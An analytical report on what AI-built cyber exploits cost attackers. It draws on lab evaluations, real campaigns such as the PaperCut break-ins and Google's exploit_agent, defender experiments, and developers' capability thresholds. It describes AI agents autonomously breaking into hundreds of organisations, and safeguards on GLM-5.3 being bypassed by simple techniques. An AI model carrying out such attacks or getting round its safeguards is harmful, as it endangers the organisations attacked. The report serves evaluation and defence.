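The figures are very uncertain, because Hacktron reports only one result per model on this target. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%, which would put Mythos 5.1's cost per successful adaptation at about $4,000. The comparison between closed and open-weight models is also weak. If two of the five models had succeeded at random, there would be a one in ten chance that they were the two closed ones. The budgets were unequal too, since GPT-5.6 Sol's success cost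 about five times as much as GLM-5.3's run.

Hacktron sells security testing and has a partnership with OpenAI, so it has a commercial interest in how capable these models look. It suggests that attackers' reliance on weaker open-weight models may help explain why PHP2Shell had led to so few known break-ins. That is possible, but five runs can't establish it. There may also have been more break-ins than anyone knew of. A security specialist says in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later.

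Whether adaptation is worth paying for depends on how many targets have the same deployment. Suppose the attacker with 1,000 targets adapts the exploit to each one for $100. Total spending rises from $7,000 to $107,000, so the cost per victim falls below $350 only if the success rate rises from 2% to above about 31%. If each group of ten targets has the same deployment, the attacker needs only 100 adaptations, and a success rate of about 5% is enough. Tom's Hardware reports that many vulnerable PHP servers run exactly the same version, so an attacker should be able to reuse some adaptations, though the software around PHP may still differ.

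A live target can bring difficulties that a practice copy doesn't have. In *Breaking into PostHog*, Jaiswal describes using Claude to exploit a known Chrome flaw on the production servers of PostHog, an analytics company. With Opus 4.6, the exploit worked on his local copy but stalled on the real server, which was slightly different. He switched to Opus 4.8, which succeeded after much back-and-forth with him. The whole effort took about 36 hours.

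Other attackers can also interfere. A researcher put a bitcoin prize on a server vulnerable to PHP2Shell, and Hacktron asked Mythos to adapt its existing exploits to that server. The model got one working on a near-identical local copy in under two hours. But competitors kept crashing the real server, and the model had still not broken in after more than five hours. Someone else won about three hours after a usable page first appeared on the server, according to Cybernews' *Researcher hacks into "Steal My Bitcoin" server in PHP security test*.

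### Defenders and detection

Nobody responded to the attacks on AISI's ranges, although in April 2026 AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2025 that evaluations often neglected how attackers hide from defenders and maintain access to compromised systems.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the first evidence on active defenders. In it, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. The table shows how many secrets the attacker captured within an hour when Opus 4.6 also ran the defence.

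| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent in control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The single defending agent in control of every machine cost only $2.81 on the small network and $1.31 on the large one. Placing one agent on one machine made little difference on the large network, because the attacker could use other machines with the same flaw. According to the paper's summary, defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but that range excludes these single-machine defences.

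The experiment mostly measured whether a defender could close the holes before the attacker used them, so the zeros don't show that the agents were good at catching an intruder. The defenders knew the network and had its administrators' passwords. On the small network, the agent in control secured every machine within three minutes, while the attacker took 29 minutes to capture its first secret when there was no defender. On the large network, the defenders made every server unreachable, which would stop a company's own work as well as the attack.

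Two exercises on another platform, one military and one enterprise, show more about how an attack unfolds against a defender, although the defender had a 30-minute head start. In the military exercise, the attacker took all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. In the enterprise exercise, the attacker still broke in against the defender, but it progressed at a third of the speed and took 45% fewer machines. A smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times sooner in the enterprise exercise but still lost 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defence. It had failed to change the stolen passwords and had locked itself out. Detection may therefore add little to an attacker's costs if the response is poor.

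These results come from companies that sell AI security tools and cyber ranges, and the companies seem to have run each setup only once. Opus 4.6 is also well behind the models that solved Zero Energy. The results show that a defender can change the outcome completely, but they aren't enough to reliably estimate how often an attack on a company with a security team would succeed.

In the cost model, defenders raise the attacker's cost per target and lower the success rate. If they raised the cost per target from $5 to $15 and cut the success rate from 2% to 1%, the attacker with 1,000 targets would pay $1,700 per victim instead of $350.

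Detection can also limit how long an attacker can reuse an exploit. Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of exposing the operation, after which the attacker must pay the $2,000 again. The attacker reaches an average of 100 targets between exposures, which yields two victims. The fixed cost is $1,000 per victim and the total cost is $1,250, no matter how many targets are on the list. Exposure probably costs the attacker less with an N-day than with a zero-day, because the flaw is already public, but defenders may still learn to recognise the attacker's code or block the servers it uses.

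A faster attack gives defenders less time to respond. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in as little as about five hours, roughly a third of its median time. If the attacker has a 5% chance of being stopped each hour, as in the earlier example, the faster run would raise the chance of finishing from 45% to 77%. RFJ adds that AISI regards the results as a lower bound. That is reasonable for the model's ability, since a better harness or a human partner might improve it, but not for its chances of success against a defended network.

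### Making money and avoiding arrest

Controlling one program is often not enough for an attacker to make money. *The WordPress Chain Massacre* (Ryan A., 2026) describes a chain that continues from an exploit for WordPress, a program for running websites. The first exploit could run code in the website's own language but did not control the machine. Ryan A. estimates that a skilled operator would usually need a few weeks to build the rest of the attack. His team built it in under an hour with OpenAI's Codex. This is one expert's estimate of his own time saved, but it suggests that models are also making some of the work after the break-in cheaper.

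Attackers who don't want to do that work can sell the exploit, and its price may have little to do with what it cost to build. *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) reports that a Searchlight Cyber researcher found such a WordPress exploit with $25 of model use. That figure leaves out the researcher's time and skill, and the exploit relied on a previously unknown flaw. Exploits for published flaws presumably sell for much less, because buyers can build their own and the number of vulnerable machines keeps falling.

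There is less evidence on the profit from each victim. Hacktron argues that stolen source code and customer data are hard to sell, while cryptocurrency and access to AI models are easy to turn into money. If so, many machines that an attacker can break into may not be worth the cost. An evaluator who knows only the cost per victim can't tell which attacks would be profitable.

The risk of prison could outweigh all the attacker's other costs combined. Suppose each victim adds a 0.1% chance of arrest, and the attacker would give up $500,000 to avoid arrest. That adds $500 per victim, more than the $350 for everything else in the example. The 0.1% and $500,000 are invented, and attackers in countries that don't prosecute them may face almost no risk. The choice of model can also affect the risk. Hacktron points out that developers monitor the use of their closed models and can trace misuse,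 whereas nobody monitors an open-weight model that runs on the attacker's own computers.

### Where an attacker can spend less

An evaluator has to attempt every flaw in the test, while many attackers need only one exploit and don't care which flaw it uses. In the Firefox tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour. It took about 12 hours to exploit eight flaws, and it never exploited the other ten. An attacker would not know in advance which flaw was easiest, but could start on several at once and stop at the first success. The attacker would then pay for the unfinished work on the others, but not for the many hours that the evaluator spent on flaws the model never exploited.

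Attackers can also choose easy targets. PostHog ran Chrome without its sandbox, so Jaiswal didn't need an exploit to escape it, and he picked a known flaw that suited the company's processors. Help Net Security reports that Haigh, of the National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given the security practices the centre commonly encounters. An attacker who can find those networks cheaply doesn't need a model that can break into a well-defended one, but this doesn't help an attacker who wants to break into one particular company.

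Human skill can turn a failing run into a success, but it adds to the cost. In April 2026, Hacktron described a Chrome exploit that Claude Opus built over a week for $2,283 in model fees, with about 20 hours of help from an expert whenever it got stuck. At $150 an hour, that help would cost $3,000, more than the model. A criminal who already has the skill may value their time at much less, and practice should reduce the hours needed for the next exploit. The size of these savings is unclear, partly because AISI did not measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker.

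Attackers can also build on earlier break-ins. RAND saw one model use the progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. Evaluators normally reset the machines between runs to prevent this, but on a real network that nobody has properly cleaned up, the second attacker may pay only for the remaining steps.

Stolen access to a model removes most of the token cost, but an attacker who uses it gives up the money they could have made by selling it. There are no good figures on how often attackers use stolen access to build exploits. The saving per victim shrinks as the number of victims grows. Even if the exploit cost nothing, the attacker with 1,000 targets would pay $250 per victim.

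An attacker can skip many of the evaluator's steps, such as testing every exploit on the fixed version of the software, comparing several models or repeating a successful run to estimate the success rate. Epoch AI's Firefox study suggests this could save a lot of money, since the successful attacks accounted for only a small part of its spending. But an attacker who gets one try at a valuable target still has to practise on an accurate copy and check that the exploit works reliably, which may cost as much as a careful evaluation.

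### How long an exploit stays useful

An attacker has limited time as well as limited money, because an exploit for a known flaw loses value as people install the fix. For a browser, the time left to use the exploit is roughly the patch gap minus the time needed to build, adapt and deliver it.

With the 19-day median gap that Xiao and colleagues found for Firefox, an expert who took two weeks to build an exploit would have five days left to use it. An attacker whose model took 12 hours, as Mythos Preview did on the slowest of its eight exploits, would have 18 and a half days. Cutting the 12 hours to one would add less than half a day, so for Firefox further gains in speed would matter much less than the gain from two weeks to 12 hours. Finding victims and persuading them to open a web page would probably take longer than building the exploit.

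By the same arithmetic, moderately faster patching may stop human experts but not models. Mozilla has moved its smaller Firefox releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If this reduced the gap to seven days, the expert who needs two weeks would be too late, but an attacker using the model would still have six and a half days left.

Microsoft publishes most Windows fixes once a month and starts distributing them the same day, so attackers and users get access to them at the same time. After about two hours of automatic preparation, Mythos Preview caused its first crash in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours. Xiao and colleagues calculate that it would have finished all eight full exploits before any computer on the Windows Autopatch schedule received the update. Because that schedule forces a restart only on day 11, an attacker who already had an account on one of the computers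 could have about a week or more to use an exploit.

These times are close to a best case. The study tested each flaw three times and counted the fastest success, so an attacker would need to run dozens of attempts in parallel to match them. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 21 Windows flaws for $15,700, in a setup that specialists had built. The study's conclusion that a lone operator could exploit a month's worth of fixes in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars goes further than these results.

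Delay raises the cost per victim even while some machines remain vulnerable. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines install the fix each week, and the attacker can't tell which. After three weeks, the success rate per target falls from 2% to 0.25%, and the cost per victim for the attacker with 1,000 targets rises from $350 to $2,800. The cost would rise less for an attacker who could cheaply recognise fixed machines.

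But patching can slow after the first few days. Cybernews reports that administrators updated about 4.3 million PHP services on each of the first two days after the release, then the pace fell sharply. According to Tom's Hardware, 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer had active support. Factory equipment and medical devices can also go unpatched for long periods because their owners can rarely take them out of service. Against such machines, a model that builds an exploit in hours has little advantage over a slower one, since the attacker has months to attack them.

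## Comparing test results with real attacks

Researchers can use records of real attacks to check whether laboratory estimates predict real outcomes, and to get figures that tests leave out, such as how many targets an attacker takes over. But the records rarely include what an attack cost, and investigators often can't tell how much of the work a model did.

GreyNoise, which studies attackers by luring them onto machines it controls, recorded one campaign in 2026 almost minute by minute. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system that turned software fixes into attacks, and Anthropic analysed accounts it had banned for misusing its models. The table adds two cases with less evidence.

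| Case | Observer | Evidence of the AI's part | Part of the attacker's cost it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCut campaign, August and September 2026 | GreyNoise | A timed record of the attacker's work, including the harness and model | Time to build the exploit, and success rate per target |
| Automatic exploit system, November 2026 | Google | The software itself, on a server its operator had left open | Human labour in the fixed cost |
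| ARTEX break-ins, from August 2026 | The FBI | Attackers' installations of a tool that needs a model | Skill and time needed per target |
| PHP2Shell, October 2026 | Cloudflare, Fastly and others | Little, for the attacks themselves | Adaptation, and success rate per target |
| Banned Claude accounts, March 2025 to March 2026 | Anthropic | The attackers' use of the model | Which work attackers hand over, without prices |

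### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut is software that organisations use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026, its maker published an advisory about two flaws. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, an outsider could chain them to run commands on the server without logging in. Some attackers were already using the flaws when the advisory came out, so the flaws would count as zero-days if classified by first use. The campaign that GreyNoise recorded began four days after the advisory, when the fix was public, so it is a real case of an attacker chaining two N-days.

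The attacker, who probably speaks Russian, set up an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on 31 August and downloaded the advisory and the versions from before and after the fix. Just under four hours later, the attacker ran code on a real victim's server, and about two hours after that gained domain admin rights, which give control of a whole Windows network. The next morning, hundreds of AI agents began working through a target list and broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the afternoon of 2 September, the attacker had taken over at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

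The four-hour figure is the most useful one for an evaluator because it measures how long the work took, which the older dates of first attacks do not. It is consistent with the laboratory results, in which models also needed hours to exploit some known flaws. The four-day delay is less remarkable, since attackers exploited 29% of the N-days in Mandiant's 2023 data within a week.

It is unclear how much of the exploit was the attacker's own work. The attacker began by searching for public exploits, and security researchers had used AI to build working attacks within a day of the disclosure, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. If the attacker found one of these, most of the four hours went to adapting and testing it.

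GreyNoise reports that the agents ran on OpenAI's Codex harness with a DeepSeek model. Its summary doesn't explain how GreyNoise saw inside the attacker's workspace, though the record even includes a prompt requesting the attacker's permission to continue. According to TechRadar, Google says only that AI was likely used in the same campaign. Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d'agents IA* notes that the human attacker set the goals and limits and decided what to do with the access.

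The success rate per target seems to have been high. The attacker had a list of 1,005 possible targets on the first afternoon but revised it several times, and GreyNoise doesn't give its final length. With 1,005 targets, 440 successes would be a rate of 44%, far above the 2% in the earlier cost example, where a victim had to open a file.

The attacker collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 servers but gained full control, through domain admin rights, at only 12 of the 395 organisations (3%). Whatever the campaign cost, the cost per victim is 33 times as high if only those 12 organisations count as victims instead of all 395.

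The 3% is much lower than a range test would suggest. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the chain in 63% of the runs that got into the first machine. However, those tests included only networks with a working route, while some PaperCut victims may have had none. The PaperCut attacker also left many victims alone for days. GreyNoise's timeline lists 78 victims in the first hour of the main campaign, and the attacker apparently gained domain admin at eight of them, or about 10%. The rate among later victims was much lower, so the attacker's attention may have limited the results more than the agents' ability did.

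When the attacker gained full control, it took between five and 144 minutes from the first access. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours. The difference is weak evidence about the models, because PaperCut runs with extensive rights on Windows by default and usually connects to the system that manages an organisation's accounts. Times measured on a range built to be hard can be much longer than an attacker needs for the easiest of several hundred victims.

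A Cloudflare filter stopped at least one of the campaign's attempts. The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but GreyNoise's table lists 20 compromised servers in eight of them, including China and Kazakhstan. Such mistakes could increase the risk of arrest for an attacker who relies on certain governments' tolerance, and a test that measures only whether the model reaches the goal would not detect them.

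### Google's automatic exploit system

In September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later, Google reported that attackers were automating both the search for flaws and their exploitation, with no human involved.

The evidence came from an exposed server that held a system called exploit_agent. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes how the system used several language models to compare versions of popular web applications from before and after a fix, look for the flaw, write an exploit and run it. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A configuration file contained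 a comment describing the system as a "pilot".

This is good evidence that somebody built and ran such a system, but weak evidence of how well it worked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google does not say how many victims there were or establish that an exploit from the system led to the stolen data. The thieves could have used stolen passwords or exploits that a person wrote. Nobody can calculate a success rate or a cost per success without knowing how many fixes the system examined, how many attacks it launched and how many tokens it used.

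If the system works, it removes most of the human labour from the fixed cost of each new exploit. The operator would pay for tokens each time a supplier published a fix, but would not need to be present. This would matter most for minor web applications, whose few users might not justify paying a specialist to write an exploit.

Google announced the findings under the title *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), but it expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks only in the next three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Both claims can be true if exploit_agent automates the break-in but leaves later decisions to a person.

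Other attackers use ready-made tools. On 13 November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free security-testing kit that criminals had used against banks, government departments and others. Hindustan Times reports that some of these attacks went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and that the FBI thinks the kit lets people with little technical skill run complex campaigns. The attackers mostly connected it to cheap Chinese models, so an evaluator who tests only the most capable closed models would not test the combination these attackers mostly used.

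Google also found stolen model access advertised at $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to TechRadar. At its cheapest cut-off, Leaf's chain used 195 million tokens per success, which would cost about $20 to $4,900 at those rates, compared with $156 at the price assumed earlier. The range presumably covers models of very different quality, so stolen access to a good one may not save an attacker money.

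### PHP2Shell after the first weeks

The PHP2Shell flaws looked ideal for an attacker with a capable model, because tens of millions of servers reported a vulnerable version and the corrected code was public. Hindustan Times reports that a video of an attack and an early copy of the corrected code had appeared before the official fix of 21 October. That might explain an exploitation attempt that, according to Infosecurity Magazine, took place four days before the disclosure, although the attacker could also have found the flaws independently.

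By late October, nobody had shown that the millions of attempts had led to large-scale break-ins, and little had changed by mid-November. Hindustan Times' account of Google's report describes hundreds of supposed exploits, probably written with AI, that didn't work against the PHP flaws, but it describes no mass break-in. Less than four weeks had passed since the fix, so some victims may not yet have known they had been broken into.

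Because some of the published exploits were broken, the number published is not a reliable measure of what models can do. Security teams had to test each one to see whether it worked, and an attacker who downloaded them would have had to do the same. Laboratory tests use graders to make the same check.

The difficulty of adapting an exploit to each deployment may partly explain the lack of known break-ins using PHP2Shell. PaperCut is a standard product, so one attacker could use much the same exploit hundreds of times. This difference fits the earlier cost model, in which the cost of adapting an exploit to each target quickly exceeds the fixed cost. But these are only two cases, and they differ in other ways. PHP2Shell got far more publicity, and administrators updated millions of servers in the first two days.

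### What attackers asked Anthropic's models to do

Anthropic can see what attackers ask its models to do, which investigators of break-ins usually can't. It studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and matched their actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) reports totals of 13,873 actions and 482 techniques, covering all 14 tactics in the catalogue.

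Two-thirds of the accounts (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, such as by writing malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But the use of AI after a break-in grew during the year. Its use to search for accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

These figures show where attackers used AI, which may not be where it helped them most. An attacker may ask for a malware script that would have taken an hour to write by hand, then ask one question whose answer gets them past the step where their break-in was stuck. The preparation category also covers much more than exploits, so the 67.3% doesn't show that two-thirds of attackers lacked an exploit.

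Anthropic also gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts rated medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Part of this increase could come from changes in which accounts Anthropic caught. Because the score includes the model's contribution, accounts that hand more of an attack to the model also tend to score higher.

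Anthropic concludes that the harness, the software built around the model, identifies dangerous attackers better than the number of techniques they use. An espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers did. The difference was that its operators had used an agent to coordinate the steps. This supports testing whole chains, because counting techniques would have made the campaign look ordinary.

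Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls exploit development at scale a danger but considers the risk from AI "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", meaning all the phases of an attack together. In one case, attackers stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider in roughly 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work, according to Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying*.

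None of the cyber cases in that report involved Fable or Mythos models. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the three models from those families in *ExploitBench*'s main results never exploited a V8 flaw to run code. So a zero on a hard exploitation benchmark isn't evidence that a model is harmless. The cases also can't confirm or refute the laboratory results for Mythos, since the attackers didn't use it.

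### What the records miss

All these cases come from attacks that somebody noticed. Google found exploit_agent because its operator left a server exposed, and GreyNoise had been tracking one of the PaperCut attacker's addresses since July. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in the records, which therefore probably understate how competent attackers are.

Uneven detection can also distort AI's apparent share of attacks. Google says current AI tools sacrifice stealth for speed, which makes them easier to detect. Suppose attackers run 100 campaigns with AI and 300 without it, and investigators detect half of the AI campaigns and a tenth of the others. The records would contain 50 campaigns with AI and 30 without, so AI would appear to be involved in 63% of attacks when the true share was 25%.

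Evidence from real attacks can also understate how much attackers use AI. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* that most attackers' use of AI happens on their own machines, where defenders can't see it. Investigators who find a well-made exploit may be unable to tell that a model wrote it. Anthropic can see that work only on its own models, and Mishcon de Reya notes that skilled attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched. Anthropic also analysed only the banned accounts for which it had enough detail, and it describes the cases in its September report as notable rather than typical.

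Nearly everyone publishing these findings sells something related to them. Google's announcement promotes its AI defence product, GreyNoise and Cardiet's employer Vectra sell security services, and Anthropic sells the models. Their dates and counts are therefore easier to trust than words like "era" and "threshold", because victims and other investigators can contradict a false count. GreyNoise, for example, worked with incident-response firms to notify the PaperCut victims. Commercial interest doesn't always lead to alarm. According to Hindustan Times, Google's Mandiant wrote in March 2026 that it did not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches.

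### Whether exploits were the bottleneck

On one reading of this evidence, the difficulty of writing exploits held attackers back, and models have removed that obstacle. The PaperCut campaign supports this reading, since one attacker went from an advisory to hundreds of victims in about two days. The exploit_agent tool also supports it, if it works as Google describes.

The competing view is that motive, the work of adapting an exploit, and the difficulty of making money from access still limit attacks. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, but faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. PHP2Shell's many attempts and few known break-ins also fit this view, as do the PaperCut victims whom the attacker left alone.

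Neither case is decisive. PHP2Shell may have led to few break-ins because a reliable exploit was still hard to build with the models most attackers had. If so, the difficulty of building exploits was still limiting attacks. The PaperCut attacker may have ignored most victims because the plan was to sell the access to other groups. Those groups could then have supplied the missing skills, as they do in many ransomware attacks. GreyNoise doesn't know whether the attacker meant to pass the access on.

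The overall counts don't settle the dispute either. Help Net Security reports that Google found disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. If both grew at the same rate, attackers had more flaws to choose from but were no more likely to exploit any given one. Cheaper exploits should eventually raise the share of flaws that attackers exploit, unless something else is holding attackers back.

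The first reading seems mostly right for simple flaws in standard products that anyone can reach over the internet. For those flaws, the laboratory finding that a model can build an exploit in hours predicted what an attacker could do. The second reading seems closer for flaws that need new work on each target, and for what happens after the break-in. In those cases, an evaluator's cost per success is a poor predictor of the number of victims, even if it accurately reflects the cost of the exploit.

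To tell the two readings apart, investigators would need to know, for the same flaw, how many machines were vulnerable, how many the attacker tried, how many break-ins succeeded and how many led to theft or extortion. The PaperCut record covers the middle stages unusually well, but it doesn't include the final number of targets or any sign of what the attacker earned.

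## Reporting the result and deciding how long it holds

An evaluator's estimate covers only part of an attack's cost, and it can mislead anyone who doesn't know which part. A usable report states eight things.

| What the report states | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The specification of the attack | Readers apply the result to a different attacker, or mistake a crash for an exploit |
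| The exact model version, its safeguards and the test date | Readers credit the public product with results from a version without refusals |
| The harness, including any coaching | Nobody can tell a weak model from weak tools |
| The budget cap for each run | A run that stopped too early looks like a lack of skill |
| Attempts and successes, with a range | One lucky run looks like a reliable ability |
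| The grading rule | Remembered answers and exploits through other flaws pass as successes |
| What the cost includes | Readers take the price of one more exploit for the price of the first |
| Which attacker costs are estimates | Guesses look like measurements |

After finding that GLM-5.3 relied on remembered code, Irregular warned that grading answers only on correctness could mislead decisions about deployment, Help Net Security reports.

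A complete claim about Leaf could use the results of the 40 earlier runs. The model, test date and set-up costs below are invented.

> In the first week of November 2026, version 2.1 of Model M, with its refusals switched off, chained two published flaws, one in Leaf 5.0 and one in its operating system. It succeeded in 12 of 40 separate runs (30%, with a 95% range of 17% to 47%). All default defences were on, but nobody was defending the machine. The model had the advisories, fixes and source code, a standard harness that condenses long histories, and no coaching or human help. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and extending the unfinished runs to 200 million produced no more successes. A run counted as a success only if its attack ran a program outside the sandbox on a fresh machine and failed when either flaw was fixed. At $0.80 per million tokens, each success cost $227 (range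 about $150 to $410), excluding $6,000 of preliminary runs and 80 hours of staff time. The test did not measure the cost of finding targets, delivering the file or avoiding detection. If each target costs $5 and 2% of attacks succeed, an attacker with 1,000 targets would pay about $260 per victim, $250 of which depends on those two assumptions.

Someone in search of a headline could draw a very different claim from the same data:

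> AI can hack Leaf users for as little as $10.

Two of the 40 runs succeeded within their first 12.5 million tokens, at $10 each. But nobody could have known in advance which two would succeed, and running all 40 to that point would have cost $400, or $200 per success. The headline also omits that the model's refusals were off and that the victim has to open the file on a machine without the fixes.

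In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an old flaw that the model found in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found it cost under $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because the whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000.

It would be just as wrong to say that the attack on Leaf costs at least $150, because the range covers only one method.

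### How results enter decisions

AI companies use such results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for cyber capability.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Safeguards before deployment |
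| Critical | Find zero-days of every severity and turn them into working exploits, with no human intervention, "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from only a general goal | Safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model |

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In August 2026, it wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it rated the model Critical. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first offered the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

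OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench*. OpenAI suspected that the model's training data might have included those flaws, so the company built a private test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra exploited these to run code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, using far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one chain that escaped the browser's sandbox and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

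This evidence doesn't quite match the wording of the threshold. The two benchmarks test known flaws, while the first Critical condition concerns zero-days. The expert-led work is directly relevant to zero-days, but it covered one browser and one operating system rather than "many" systems, and OpenAI doesn't say how much the experts helped. The decision still seems reasonable, because rating a model too low could give many people a dangerous tool, whereas rating it too high causes some delay. But the rating doesn't prove that Astra met every part of the definition.

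Anthropic's stated reasons for restricting Mythos Preview in April 2026 were more about timing. Carlini and colleagues expect strong models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could gain the advantage in the short run if AI companies release such models carelessly. Anthropic therefore gave the model first to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could begin securing important software before similar models became widely available. As evidence, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits on a set of Firefox flaws, where the previous model, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

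Unlike a threshold, a head start has an end date. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that comparable models "have now arrived" and that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. By then, the selected defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic itself had reported still had no known fix in November.

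Z.ai's own results also affected its release. Axios reports that the company held back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Results that arrive after an open-weight release are of little use, because nobody can recall the model.

### Thresholds without a price

Neither of OpenAI's thresholds includes the attacker's cost, and cost was not among Anthropic's main reasons either. A model that builds an exploit for $200 and one that needs $200,000 could therefore get the same rating, although far more attackers can afford the first. A fall in price would not trigger a new assessment. The Critical definition also gives little weight to N-days, since a model could cheaply exploit every newly fixed flaw without being able to find any zero-days.

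The High threshold comes closest, because "bottlenecks to scaling" are largely about cost. But it gives no figure, so two evaluators with the same results could disagree about whether a model had removed a bottleneck.

A developer could add a condition that is met if a small criminal group could build working exploits for half of all newly fixed serious flaws, within a week of each fix, for under $5,000 each. The figures are only illustrative, but an evaluator could test the condition. Because token prices can change overnight and a company could keep the measured cost high by using a poor harness, the condition would work better as a trigger for a full review than as the sole basis for a rating.

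### How CAISI reports its results

Governments also publish assessments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an earlier Z.ai model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, then tested a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table compares the two assessments with the list above.

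| Item | GLM-5.2 report | Kimi K3 report |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | *ExploitBench*'s 41 flaws, with the fix supplied | The same flaws, and The Last Ones |
| Model and safeguards | Both given, including the compressed format of the weights | Safeguards given |
| Harness | Described, with automatic coaching on | Not described |
| Budget | 300 messages per task | 100 million tokens per run on the range; none given for exploits |
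| Attempts and successes | A score with its standard error, but no number of runs | Code execution on 0 of 41 flaws; 1 of 10 runs on the range |
| Grading rule | Share of *ExploitBench*'s abilities obtained | The same, with a count for each ability |
| Cost | None | None |
| Attacker's other costs | None | No estimate, but a note that the range has no defenders |

The GLM-5.2 report describes the set-up better. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that a faulty installation wasn't holding the model back. The Kimi K3 report describes the outcome better. Kimi K3 scored 32% on *ExploitBench* without achieving code execution on any of the flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. A reader who saw only the 32% might assume that the model could build about a third of the exploits.

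The two reports also give different scores for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, 21.4% and 24%, without explaining why. The first score has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the gap could just about be due to chance, but it could also be due to a change in the set-up.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.3 is 54.4%, far above the success rate Anthropic measured. CAISI's scoring helps explain the difference. CAISI gives Mythos Preview 57.2% when it counts the share of abilities, so Z.ai probably counted abilities too, and the two models are again about equal.

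The missing cost is the most serious gap for anyone estimating what an attacker would pay. CAISI could probably fill it with little extra work, because its tests on security puzzles already limit models by "weighted tokens". These count a token the model reads as a fraction of a token it writes, much as developers' prices do.

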